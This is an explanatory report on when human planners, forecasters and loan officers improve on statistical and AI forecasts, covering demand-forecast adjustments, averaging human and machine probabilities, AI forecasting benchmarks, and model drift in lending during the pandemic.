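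Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners often chose a number that demand was unlikely to exceed, so it was unfair to judge their upward changes by the accuracy figures. But the planners called these numbers forecasts, which could mislead their colleagues, and they had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was appropriate.

Clear instructions may not prevent this. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments in which forecasters still allowed for the service level (the target probability of not running out) even though researchers told them to forecast the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. Their own experiment had 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, and used service levels of 85% and 98.5%. A high service level led people to forecast too much, especially during promotions. Fahimnia and colleagues found no compelling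 evidence that it mattered whether the product was perishable.

Poor software can also lead planners to adjust forecasts. At the retailer, the machine's forecasts were less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal last week's. Where its planners lowered the forecasts, the mean error was 40.9% for the machine, 28.5% after adjustment and 24.5% for this simple rule. The planners improved on the machine but would have done better to use the simple rule. The manufacturers' downward adjustments are more impressive, because the error after adjustment was 26.6%, well below the simple rule's 41.4%.

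None of the four companies had tuned its statistical methods properly, so these results don't show how much planners could add to a good modern model. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, Trapero's group later built a promotion model that was more accurate than the experts. People's biases almost disappeared when De Baets and Harvey gave them statistical forecasts that fully included promotions.

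### When adjustments raise profit

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment that directly measured profit, which is what companies ultimately care about. The experiment took place at a chain of car parts shops, where an algorithm used a forecast for each part to decide how much to stock. Kesavan and colleagues divided the parts into two groups and let the company's merchants change the forecasts for one group before the algorithm used them. The algorithm still made the stocking decision, so merchants didn't have to combine their forecasts with the costs of overstocking and running out.

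In an experiment covering 17,476 parts and 24 merchants, letting merchants adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average. The two groups of parts had similar profit margins, stock levels and suppliers before the experiment. The profit gain remained when the researchers changed the assumed cost of holding stock or left out parts with no sales.

These merchants did have useful knowledge. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues explain when an adjustment reduces random error. Let *e* be the machine's forecast minus actual demand, and *a* the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

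var(*e* + *a*) = var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*).

An adjustment adds its own variance, var(*a*). The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Twice its size must exceed var(*a*) for the adjustments to reduce the overall variance. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130 through the covariance, a net reduction of about 1,770. The average adjustment was close to zero, so the merchants succeeded by changing the right forecasts rather than by shifting all of them up or down.

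The benefit varied greatly between parts. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by how much each had earned in the year before the experiment. Merchants' adjustments reduced the average squared error by 29% for the top half but had no clear effect on accuracy for the bottom half. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain in profit. In two of the lower tenths, adjustments clearly reduced profit. The researchers expected merchants to be more motivated to get important products right, and the results fit that.

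Adjustments also improved forecasts for new products, reducing the squared error by 61% for the 521 parts whose sales were still growing. They made practically no difference for established parts. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports a similar pattern among managers who could override a model's stocking recommendations. The managers were more likely to override the model for new parts and when demand was volatile, and their decisions were better than the model's in those cases. A model has little data on a new product, but an experienced merchant may remember how a similar one sold.

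A less accurate forecast can be more profitable because forecasting too high and too low can have different costs. Suppose a shop earns 30 dollars on each part it sells and loses 5 on each one left over. The machine forecasts sales of 10, the merchant raises this to 20, and customers want 14. If the shop stocks exactly the forecast amount, following the machine loses four sales, worth 120 dollars, while following the merchant leaves six parts unsold, at a cost of 30. The merchant's error is 6 and the machine's is 4, so the forecast value added is −2, but the shop is 90 dollars better off with the merchant's forecast. The merchant would gain less by forecasting too high if the algorithm already allowed for these costs.

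Average error across products can also mislead, because some errors matter more than others. If a merchant reduces the error by 10 units on a part that earns 30 dollars and increases it by 20 units on one that earns 50 cents, the forecasts become less accurate overall, but profit probably rises. In the experiment, adjustments raised profit more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, although accuracy didn't clearly change for either group.

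So the experiment doesn't contradict the pooled study. Both found that many adjustments achieve little. The pooled study gives a slow seller the same weight as a bestseller, while profit depends mostly on the bestsellers. The experiment also covered only one chain with one forecasting system, and other companies' merchants may be less well informed.

### Correcting the adjustments

Fildes and colleagues tested four remedies on data from the four companies they studied. They used roughly the first 80% of each company's data to develop the corrections and the rest to test them. The table shows median percentage errors in the test data.

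| Method | Manufacturers, upward | Manufacturers, downward | Retailer, upward | Retailer, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 21.0 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 28.0 |
| Planner's adjusted forecast | 21.7 | 18.3 | 41.8 | 19.4 |
| Statistical correction | 18.9 | 18.4 | 21.1 | 11.8 |
| Average of machine and adjusted forecast | 18.1 | 16.9 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Cancel the smallest half of changes | 20.0 | 18.4 | 35.6 | 21.3 |
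| Cancel half of the changes in the wrong direction | 18.0 | 17.0 | 32.9 | 18.0 |

The statistical correction uses past data to estimate how much weight to give the machine's forecast and the planner's change, with separate weights for upward and downward changes. Suppose sales have typically exceeded the machine's forecast by only 60% of what planners added, but have fallen short of it by the full amount they subtracted. If a planner then raises a forecast from 100 to 150, the company uses 130, and if she lowers it to 70, the company uses 70.

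This correction helped most at the retailer, where planners' numbers were furthest from a true forecast. It made no difference to the manufacturers' downward changes, which were already nearly the right size. For their upward changes, it reduced the mean error from 42.5% to 32.9%, still slightly above the machine's own 32.3%. By that measure, the correction removed nearly all the error planners had added, but it did not recover much useful information from their changes. Correcting planners' bias also improved their forecasts in the larger pooled study.

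Planners may change their behaviour once the company starts correcting their adjustments. A planner who knows that the software will keep only 60% of each increase may enter a larger one, or stop taking care over the number. Fildes and colleagues warn of both reactions, and tests on old data can't detect either.

Averaging the model's forecast with the manager's needs no past data. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined statistical models with managers' intuition in five business forecasting situations and considered a simple rule of 50% model and 50% manager. The combination always showed synergy, doing better than either alone. On average, it increased R², the share of variation a forecast explains, by 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two.

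Blattberg and Hoch's rule works best when the manager forecasts without seeing the model's answer. If a planner starts from the machine's number, averaging halves her adjustment, as in the first sauce example. This helps when her adjustments are too large and hurts when they are too small. Halving improved the retailer's upward adjustments but raised the median error for its downward ones from 19.4% to 23.2%. It also lowered the median error for the manufacturers' downward adjustments, but that result came from only one of the three companies.

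A company could instead allow changes only when the planner names an event, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer. In a survey of 149 forecasters by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies in the study did so effectively. Researchers haven't measured this remedy as directly as the others. Fildes and Goodwin estimated that preventing half of the manufacturers' upward changes in the wrong direction would improve accuracy by 7 percentage points, but the estimate assumes the company can tell which changes those are. A planner can also name an event to justify almost any change.

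Banning small changes is easier to enforce, but it produced mixed results in the test data. It lowered the median error for upward changes but raised it for the retailer's downward changes, because many small cuts were in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues concluded that the ban was unlikely to improve accuracy, though it would save time.

Naming the event would probably work better if the planner also saw how similar events had affected sales. The company could then use the average effect of past promotions unless the planner had a specific reason to expect something different. Fildes and colleagues found that three of the companies' systems had a place for notes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't use the notes to explain their own past changes.

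The newest remedy, proposed in *Light-touch forecasting* (van der Staak, Basten and colleagues, 2025), aims to save planners' time. The paper analysed more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions from two companies' cases and found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a cut, but bad at choosing the size of an increase. Its method relies on planners for what they do well and otherwise involves them as little as possible. A company following this principle might ask the planner only to mark the sauce as "up" and let a statistical rule set the size of the increase.

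*Light-touch forecasting* was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it reduced planning time by 38%. That would be a considerable saving for a company like the drug manufacturer in the four-company study, where 17 forecast review meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time. But the method depends on planners adjusting forecasts in the right direction, and at the four companies, a third or more of their increases were in the wrong direction.

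The remedies differ in what they require and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | What the company needs | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical correction | Past machine forecasts, adjustments and sales | Large improvement at the retailer, small or none at the manufacturers | Planners may change their behaviour |
| Averaging | Ideally, a separate forecast from the planner | Better than model or manager alone in all five of Blattberg and Hoch's cases | Halves good adjustments as well as bad ones |
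| Named events only | Recorded reasons and past results | No direct measurement; 7 points if it prevented half of the wrong increases | Planners can find a reason for almost anything |
| Light-touch forecasting | Planners who know the right direction | Similar accuracy, 38% less time | Saves time but doesn't improve accuracy |

A company can also save time by having its planners review only some products. Van Hove (2024), in *A planner centric approach*, argues that there is little need to adjust forecasts for products that are less important or easy to forecast. He describes how the food company Kraft Heinz tracks the share of computer forecasts that planners leave alone because changing them would add little or no accuracy. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) similarly distinguishes frequent forecasts, where human time brings less return, from rare but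 important ones, such as how much data centre capacity Google will need in several years.

The car-parts chain could have made this choice in advance, because it knew which parts had earned the most the year before. Adjustments to the top 30% of parts raised profit by slightly more than the overall net gain, and adjustments to the other 70% together reduced profit slightly.

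## Event forecasting: averaging human and machine probabilities

Demand planners usually start from the machine's forecast and adjust it. An election forecaster can instead write down her own probability before she sees the machine's, and her employer can average the two. Whether the average beats the machine depends on how accurate she is and how often she and the machine make the same mistakes.

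### Probabilities and the Brier score

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. In early 2026, for example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a share listing with the US regulator before 15 March. Questions about conflicts and economic releases can take the same form: for example, whether a country's next inflation figure will exceed 3%.

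The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the governing party a 70% chance of winning and a machine gives it 50%. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the party wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if it loses. The machine scores 0.25 either way, as does anyone who answers 50% to any question. One election is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, so people compare average scores over many questions.

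The average of the two forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16 if the party wins. That is slightly better than 0.17, the mean of the two separate scores. For any two probabilities *p* and *q*,

score of the average = mean of the two scores − (*p* − *q*)²/4.

Averaging the two forecasts is at least as good as choosing one of them at random. Over many questions, the average beats the machine if the person's Brier score is worse than the machine's by less than half the average squared difference between their probabilities. If their forecasts are typically 20 percentage points apart, the average squared difference is 0.04, so averaging helps as long as the person's score is less than 0.02 worse than the machine's.

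### When the errors are correlated

The employer may do better by giving the more accurate forecaster more weight. Suppose the person and the machine each predict how many seats a party will win. Neither is biased, but the person's typical error (the standard deviation) is 12 seats and the machine's is 10. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors and *w* the weight on the person. The average squared error of the combination is

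144*w*² + 100(1 − *w*)² + 240*rw*(1 − *w*).

With no weight on the person, this is 100. If *w* is very small, the terms in *w*² are negligible and the expression is close to 100 − (200 − 240*r*)*w*. Giving the person a little weight therefore helps only if 240*r* is less than 200, that is, if *r* is below 10/12, or about 0.83. In general, the less accurate forecaster should get some weight if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one.

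The best weight on the person is (100 − 120*r*)/(244 − 240*r*).

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | None | 10.0 | 10.7 |

Equal weights work well when the errors are fairly independent, but they beat the machine alone only if the correlation is below 0.65. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the person's forecast a weight of −0.29, which moves the combined forecast away from the person's. In theory that would reduce the error to 9.9, but it would be reckless unless the employer knew the correlation very precisely.

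A person can be a better partner for the machine than a second machine, even if she is less accurate. If two machines each have an error of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error of 9.5. The person's errors have a correlation of only 0.5 with the machine's, so she can bring the error down to 9.3. In 2022 Mark Steyvers and colleagues built a statistical model of such combinations. According to Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the model gives conditions under which a person and a machine together outperform a team of people or a team of machines.

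Correlations are harder to interpret when the forecasts are probabilities, because both forecasters' errors include the same randomness in the outcomes. If each event has a true chance of 50%, even a perfect forecaster misses every outcome by 50 points. Suppose the person's forecasts differ from the true chance by 12 points and the machine's by 10, and these mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The errors measured against the outcomes then have a correlation of 0.98. The average can still beat the machine, though only slightly, because the two total errors are nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.99.

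### Unknown accuracy

To set these weights, the employer must know how accurate each forecaster is. Byun and Wilder asked what a person can do when she doesn't know how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. She can easily collect its forecasts and compare them with her own, but she can't tell which were right until the outcomes are known.

She is guaranteed to gain from giving the machine some weight if its forecasts follow the truth at least a little and its errors aren't positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance must be smaller than

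lowest plausible covariance of the machine's forecast with the truth × share of noise in her forecasts,

where the noise is measured as a share of the variance. If the machine's covariance with the truth is at least 50 and 40% of the variance in her forecasts is noise, the errors' covariance must be below 20. If only 10% is noise, it must be below 5. The better she is, the less she can safely gain from a machine that makes similar mistakes.

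Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between GPT-5's errors and human forecasters' errors on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, using 7,383 human forecasts. The correlation was 0.963. After a statistical correction, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.154, both alone and combined with GPT-5's.

The 0.963 is weak evidence about how similarly people and machines forecast, because the errors in the data would be unlikely if the questions were ordinary and the outcomes correctly matched. The uncorrected human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice that of always answering 50%. GPT-5's error fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when a prompt told it to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

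Their other test used predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The model's errors had a correlation of only 0.216 with people's errors, and adding the model's predictions reduced the corrected human error by about 3%. Asking the model to reason differently from people made its errors negatively correlated with theirs in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. The relationship also changed with the topic. For experiments about attitudes to immigration, weights learned on other topics gave about six times the error of weights learned on that topic.

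### Counting the same information twice

Averaging can be too cautious when the two forecasters have independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. Based on either flag alone, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5%. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance is 83%, but averaging their separate probabilities still gives 6.5%. If the machine has only looked at the same X-ray as the doctor, its flag adds much less.

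People tend to treat agreement between two sources as independent confirmation even when both rely on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect. An analyst might read ten reports about a possible coup, then become much more confident because a model's forecast is close to hers, even though the model used many of the same reports.

Amin and colleagues worked out what this mistake costs. Let *b* measure how much everyone knew beforehand, *h* the person's information and *a* the machine's. Let λ be the share of the machine's information that she already has. If she treats its forecast as entirely new, her average squared error is

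1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *b* + *h* + *a*.

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Suppose the background knowledge is worth ten reports, the analyst has read ten more, and she has read two-thirds of what the model uses. For the table, ten reports count as 1 in the formula.

| Reports the model used | Already read by the analyst | Error of the analyst alone | Error of the model alone | Error of the analyst with the model, double counting | Error if she allowed for the overlap |
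|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

Averaging with the weakest model makes the forecaster's predictions worse, even though that model uses one report she hasn't read. Averaging with the middle model gives better forecasts than either produces alone. The strongest model would do better without her, unless she learned to allow for the overlap between its information and hers.

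If she had less than half of the model's information, even a weak model would help her. In this example, if she had more than three-quarters of it, the pair would never beat the better of the two. A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because if it draws on the same pool of sources, it picks up information she has and information she lacks in about the same proportions. These results are purely theoretical, and Amin and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap in real tasks as future work.

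### How accurate machines are now

In early comparisons, people were more accurate than language models. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that the models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In another early experiment, with 991 participants, an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo improved forecasters' accuracy by 24–28%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses and other research. That model is now long out of date, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can improve on current systems.

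ForecastBench has two kinds of question, which it weights equally. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as economic statistics and conflict data. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

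By July 2026, AI systems were forecasting almost as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The superforecasters' median still ranked first overall, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the company Lightning Rod.

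"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for the others. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and their score is based on only 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A reader of the institute's 2025 report made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd.

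Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. It compares the combined forecast of ten Pros, its top forecasters, with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
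|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Difference not significant (p = 0.94) |

The spring comparison used 99 questions. The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The best individual people still did better than the best individual bots. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of ten in spring.

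Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 a bot won a seasonal cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The matched comparison with the Pros is better evidence, because the cup's entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and luck has a large effect on a single cup. Both results suggest that a good bot is now about as accurate as a very good human forecaster on questions that resolve within a few months.

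### Whether people still improve the combination

If the Pros and the bots are equally accurate, the formula for the Brier score implies that an equal average would beat both teams, as long as they sometimes disagree. They do seem to disagree, since in spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus's spring report doesn't include a score for an average of the two teams, so the size of the gain is unknown. If their probabilities typically differed by 10 percentage points, averaging would improve the Brier score by 0.0025, an eighth of the gap between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025.

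Such a small gain may not justify the expense. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy might still pay for both, but a company with 500 routine questions probably wouldn't.

Adding weaker forecasters can make a combination worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for a team of the top ten. The same could happen if an employer averaged a strong machine's forecasts with those of ordinary people. In October 2025, the median member of the public ranked 22nd on ForecastBench, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, and the machines have improved since.

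*AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined an AI system's forecasts with a crowd's, using prediction-market prices as the crowd's forecasts. The AI system was less accurate than the market, but the combination was more accurate than the market alone. In a separate live test on 64 markets in August 2025, the system had a Brier score of 0.1002, but the sample was too small to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. Stronger systems may by now capture more of the crowd's information.

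People probably have more to add on questions that the contests leave out, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still expected them to trail top superforecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead, though nobody has tested this rigorously. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, adds that AI systems are sometimes overconfident, miss connections that other forecasters would make and can't read some web pages.

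### Machines that read human forecasts

Averaging helps most when the forecasts are independent, and a model that uses the market price isn't independent of the market. Suppose the market gives an event 60%, and a model would estimate 30% from its own research but gives 45% when it also uses the market price. Averaging that 45% with the market's 60% gives 52.5%. Whoever takes the average may intend to weight the market and the model's research equally, but this result gives the market three-quarters of the weight.

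Systems in ForecastBench's main tournament may use outside tools and information, which could include market prices. *The copier line* explains that the benchmark measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A system that only copied the price would therefore get an adjusted score of zero. The superforecasters scored −0.017, which means they improved on the price by that much. A system that ranks above them on market questions must have done more than copy the price, though it could have started from the price and adjusted it.

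Tuning a model to agree with the crowd can make its forecasts less useful. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by comparing the model's forecasts with those of Metaculus users. On about 350 live questions, the optimised prompt scored 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original. Outdated crowd forecasts are one of several possible explanations for the difference.

Machines also influence human forecasters. Riviere treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too. Hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots doesn't make the two teams independent, because a Pro and a bot may have relied on the same model's summary of the news. To find out what people add, a forecasting team would need to record people's probabilities before they consult any model, and the model's probabilities before it is given market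 prices or other human forecasts.

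## New conditions and unusual cases

The thresholds, weights and corrections described so far all come from past cases, so they work only while new cases resemble the old ones. People may have an advantage when conditions change, because they can read the news and reason about events that have never happened before. But someone first has to notice that the model has become unreliable, which is often not clear from its scores.

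### Missing facts, unfamiliar cases and changed conditions

Suppose a bank automatically approves applicants who score below 5%, and the woman with the delivery business scores 4%. If her only large client went bankrupt yesterday, hers is a broken-leg case, but her score stays at 4%, so no officer looks at her application.

Other applicants have data unlike any past borrower's. Suppose the bank's past borrowers had savings of up to 100,000 dollars, and a logistic regression found that each extra 50,000 halved the odds of default. A man applies with savings of 500,000. If the model would give him a 10% risk with no savings, it halves the odds ten times and gives him a risk of about 0.01%. A decision tree, which sorts applicants into groups, would put him with the richest past borrowers and give him about 3%. Both scores lead to automatic approval, although the bank has no evidence about people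 like him. Mail filters have a similar weakness when spammers start a new kind of campaign.

Conditions can also change for everyone at once. In a recession, 12% of the applicants with a predicted default risk of 4% might default. That is above the break-even risk of about 9% in the earlier examples, so the bank should stop approving them. But the model will keep predicting 4% until someone retrains or corrects it.

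A review band sends none of these applicants to a human reviewer. It selects people whose risk would be close to the threshold if past data were still a reliable guide, and it can't show whether the data are still reliable.

### Detecting drift and novelty

Lenders often monitor drift with the population stability index. It compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share when the bank built the model:

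index = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose the bank groups applicants by their credit-bureau scores, on which a high number means low risk. The share in the high-score band has risen from 20% to 35%, and the share in the rest has fallen from 80% to 65%. The index is

0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) − 0.15 × ln(0.65/0.80) = 0.084 + 0.031 = 0.115.

A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and above 0.25 as a large change. These cutoffs ignore sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average. The index doesn't show the direction of the change, since a fall from 35% to 20% in the high band would also give 0.115.

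One unusual applicant among thousands hardly affects the index, so the bank needs another check for individuals. A simple check is to compare each of an applicant's values with the range in the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used this method to find weather that was new to AI forecasting models. For each location and calendar month, they found the record values for temperature and wind from 1979 to 2017, then marked every later value that broke a record. A bank could also use this method to flag the man with 500,000 dollars, because his savings are five times the previous maximum.

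A range check misses strange combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, takes account of how values usually go together. Suppose income and spending have a correlation of 0.9 among past borrowers, and let *a* and *b* be an applicant's income and spending, in standard deviations above the average. The squared distance is

(*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²)/0.19.

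Someone whose income and spending are both two standard deviations above average has a squared distance of 4.2. Someone with the same income but spending two standard deviations below average has a squared distance of 80. If both values follow a bell curve, only 1% of past borrowers have a squared distance above 9.2, so the bank could send anyone above that to a loan officer.

A model can be right about an unfamiliar case. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast, an AI weather model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because the rainfall resembled past extremes elsewhere. People who review unfamiliar cases will therefore spend some of their time on ones the model got right.

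The more serious gap is that both checks use only the model's inputs and scores. If every applicant's risk triples while their recorded data stay the same, the index is zero and the bank flags nobody. The bank can discover the change only by comparing scores with repayments or learning of it from another source.

| Situation | Stability index | Check on individual inputs | Comparing scores with outcomes |
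|---|---|---|---|
| A bankrupt client who isn't in the data | Misses it | Misses it | Shows one default, too late |
| An applicant with unfamiliar data | Misses it, unless many such people apply | Usually flags it | Needs many such applicants |
| Higher risk among familiar applicants | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it after months or years |

### Car loans during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic tested lending models that had been used only in fairly stable years. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of American car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders that sell bundles of car loans to investors must report details of every loan, including whether a person or a computer approved it.

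At lenders that use both scoring software and credit analysts, the analysts decide the applications that the software neither approves nor rejects, without fully seeing how it assessed them. Directly comparing the analysts' default rates with the software's would be unfair to the analysts, because they receive the more difficult applications.

Khoei got around this with cutoffs in the FICO score, a widely used American credit score. At Nissan's finance company, the probability of automated approval jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are nearly alike, but the second is more likely to get an automated decision. Suppose that just above a cutoff, 10 more of every 100 loans are automated, and one more of every 100 defaults than the trend in credit scores would predict. If nothing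 else changes at the cutoff, automation raises the default rate among those 10 loans by 10 percentage points.

The table shows Khoei's results for about 180,000 loans with scores within 20 points of a cutoff. The gap is the default rate on automated loans minus the rate on human-approved ones, in percentage points. The intervals are calculated from her test statistics.

| Time since the loan | Average default rate | Gap before the pandemic | Change in the gap after it began | 95% interval for the change |
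|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 1.3 | +3.6 | −0.7 to 7.9 |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 0.5 | +9.1 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 1.6 | +14.3 | 2.5 to 26.1 |

Khoei found no significant difference before the pandemic. This fits the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, in which people and the algorithm did about equally well on low-risk loans. But Khoei's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference. At 36 months, the pre-pandemic gap could have been anywhere from about −11 to +15 points.

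The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The later increases are very large compared with average default rates of 0.3% to 2.7%. They apply only to borrowers whose treatment depended on the cutoff, who may have been riskier than average. The method also magnifies small differences. After the pandemic began, crossing a cutoff raised the probability of automation by only about 5.6 percentage points, so an estimated effect of 14.3 points comes from a difference of roughly 0.8 defaults per 100 loans, multiplied by about 18. If the lenders also changed something else at the cutoffs, the method would magnify the effect of that change too.

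Khoei attributes the gap to human caution. Automated loans became larger than human-approved ones, in dollars and relative to the car's value. She argues that analysts knew government aid and payment holidays had temporarily inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in some industries. A stability index could then show more applicants in the high-score band even though those applicants were no safer than before. But Khoei did not observe the analysts' reasoning, only the loan terms. Automated loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the defaults.

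Khoei then compared whole lenders, using almost 4.5 million loans. After the pandemic began, default rates at fully automated lenders rose relative to those at mixed lenders, which used some human underwriting, by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.6 at 36 months. The increase was greatest among borrowers with low credit scores. This comparison covers many more borrowers, but the two groups of lenders already differed before the pandemic, when 0.4% of the fully automated lenders' loans defaulted within a year, against 2.5% at the mixed lenders. Government aid may have helped the mixed lenders' riskier customers more. Khoei reduced this problem by comparing borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores in the same period.

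Analysts can also lower default rates just by refusing more applicants, and a manager could have made the software stricter by changing its threshold. So the study shows that the loans analysts approved did better, but not that analysts had become better than the software at telling good borrowers from bad.

*When Models Fail* is a job-market paper, which a new researcher presents when applying for academic posts, and it studies a single, very unusual shock. The gap at the two lenders narrowed in the third year after the pandemic began, as it would if they had retrained their models on newer data, so the human advantage may have been temporary.

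### Online lenders in March 2020

Some online lenders had no loan officers to take over. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) examines what they did in March 2020, using records from a platform that connects American small businesses with dozens of such lenders. Applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. But for applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the estimated chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. The lenders answered applications as quickly as before, so the extra volume hadn't overwhelmed them.

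The typical lender kept lending as it had in February, on almost unchanged terms, then suddenly cut its lending to almost nothing. These lenders mostly neither raised their prices nor favoured safer applicants, though a lender with a working model of the new risks would probably have done one or the other.

The same researchers have explained this in two ways. In the 2022 revision of the working paper, they concluded that the main cause was a shortage of money. Online lenders don't take deposits, so they depend on investors and couldn't fund new loans once their existing ones lost value. Lenders with the riskiest loans tended to stop first. More cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom less cautious ones had turned down, which is hard to explain if the applicants had become too risky.

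The published article, *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025), emphasises the role of the models. It suggests that lenders used them without adjustment until they recognised that the models no longer worked, then stopped lending. Both explanations could be true, since investors would also have been reluctant to fund loans chosen by a model they no longer trusted.

Banks kept lending to small businesses, and Ben-David and colleagues give the banks' use of soft information as one reason. But banks also had deposits to lend, so comparing them with the online lenders can't establish how much their loan officers contributed. The online lenders had no alternative to the model, so they could either keep using scores they had reason to doubt or turn away nearly everyone, including businesses that would have repaid.

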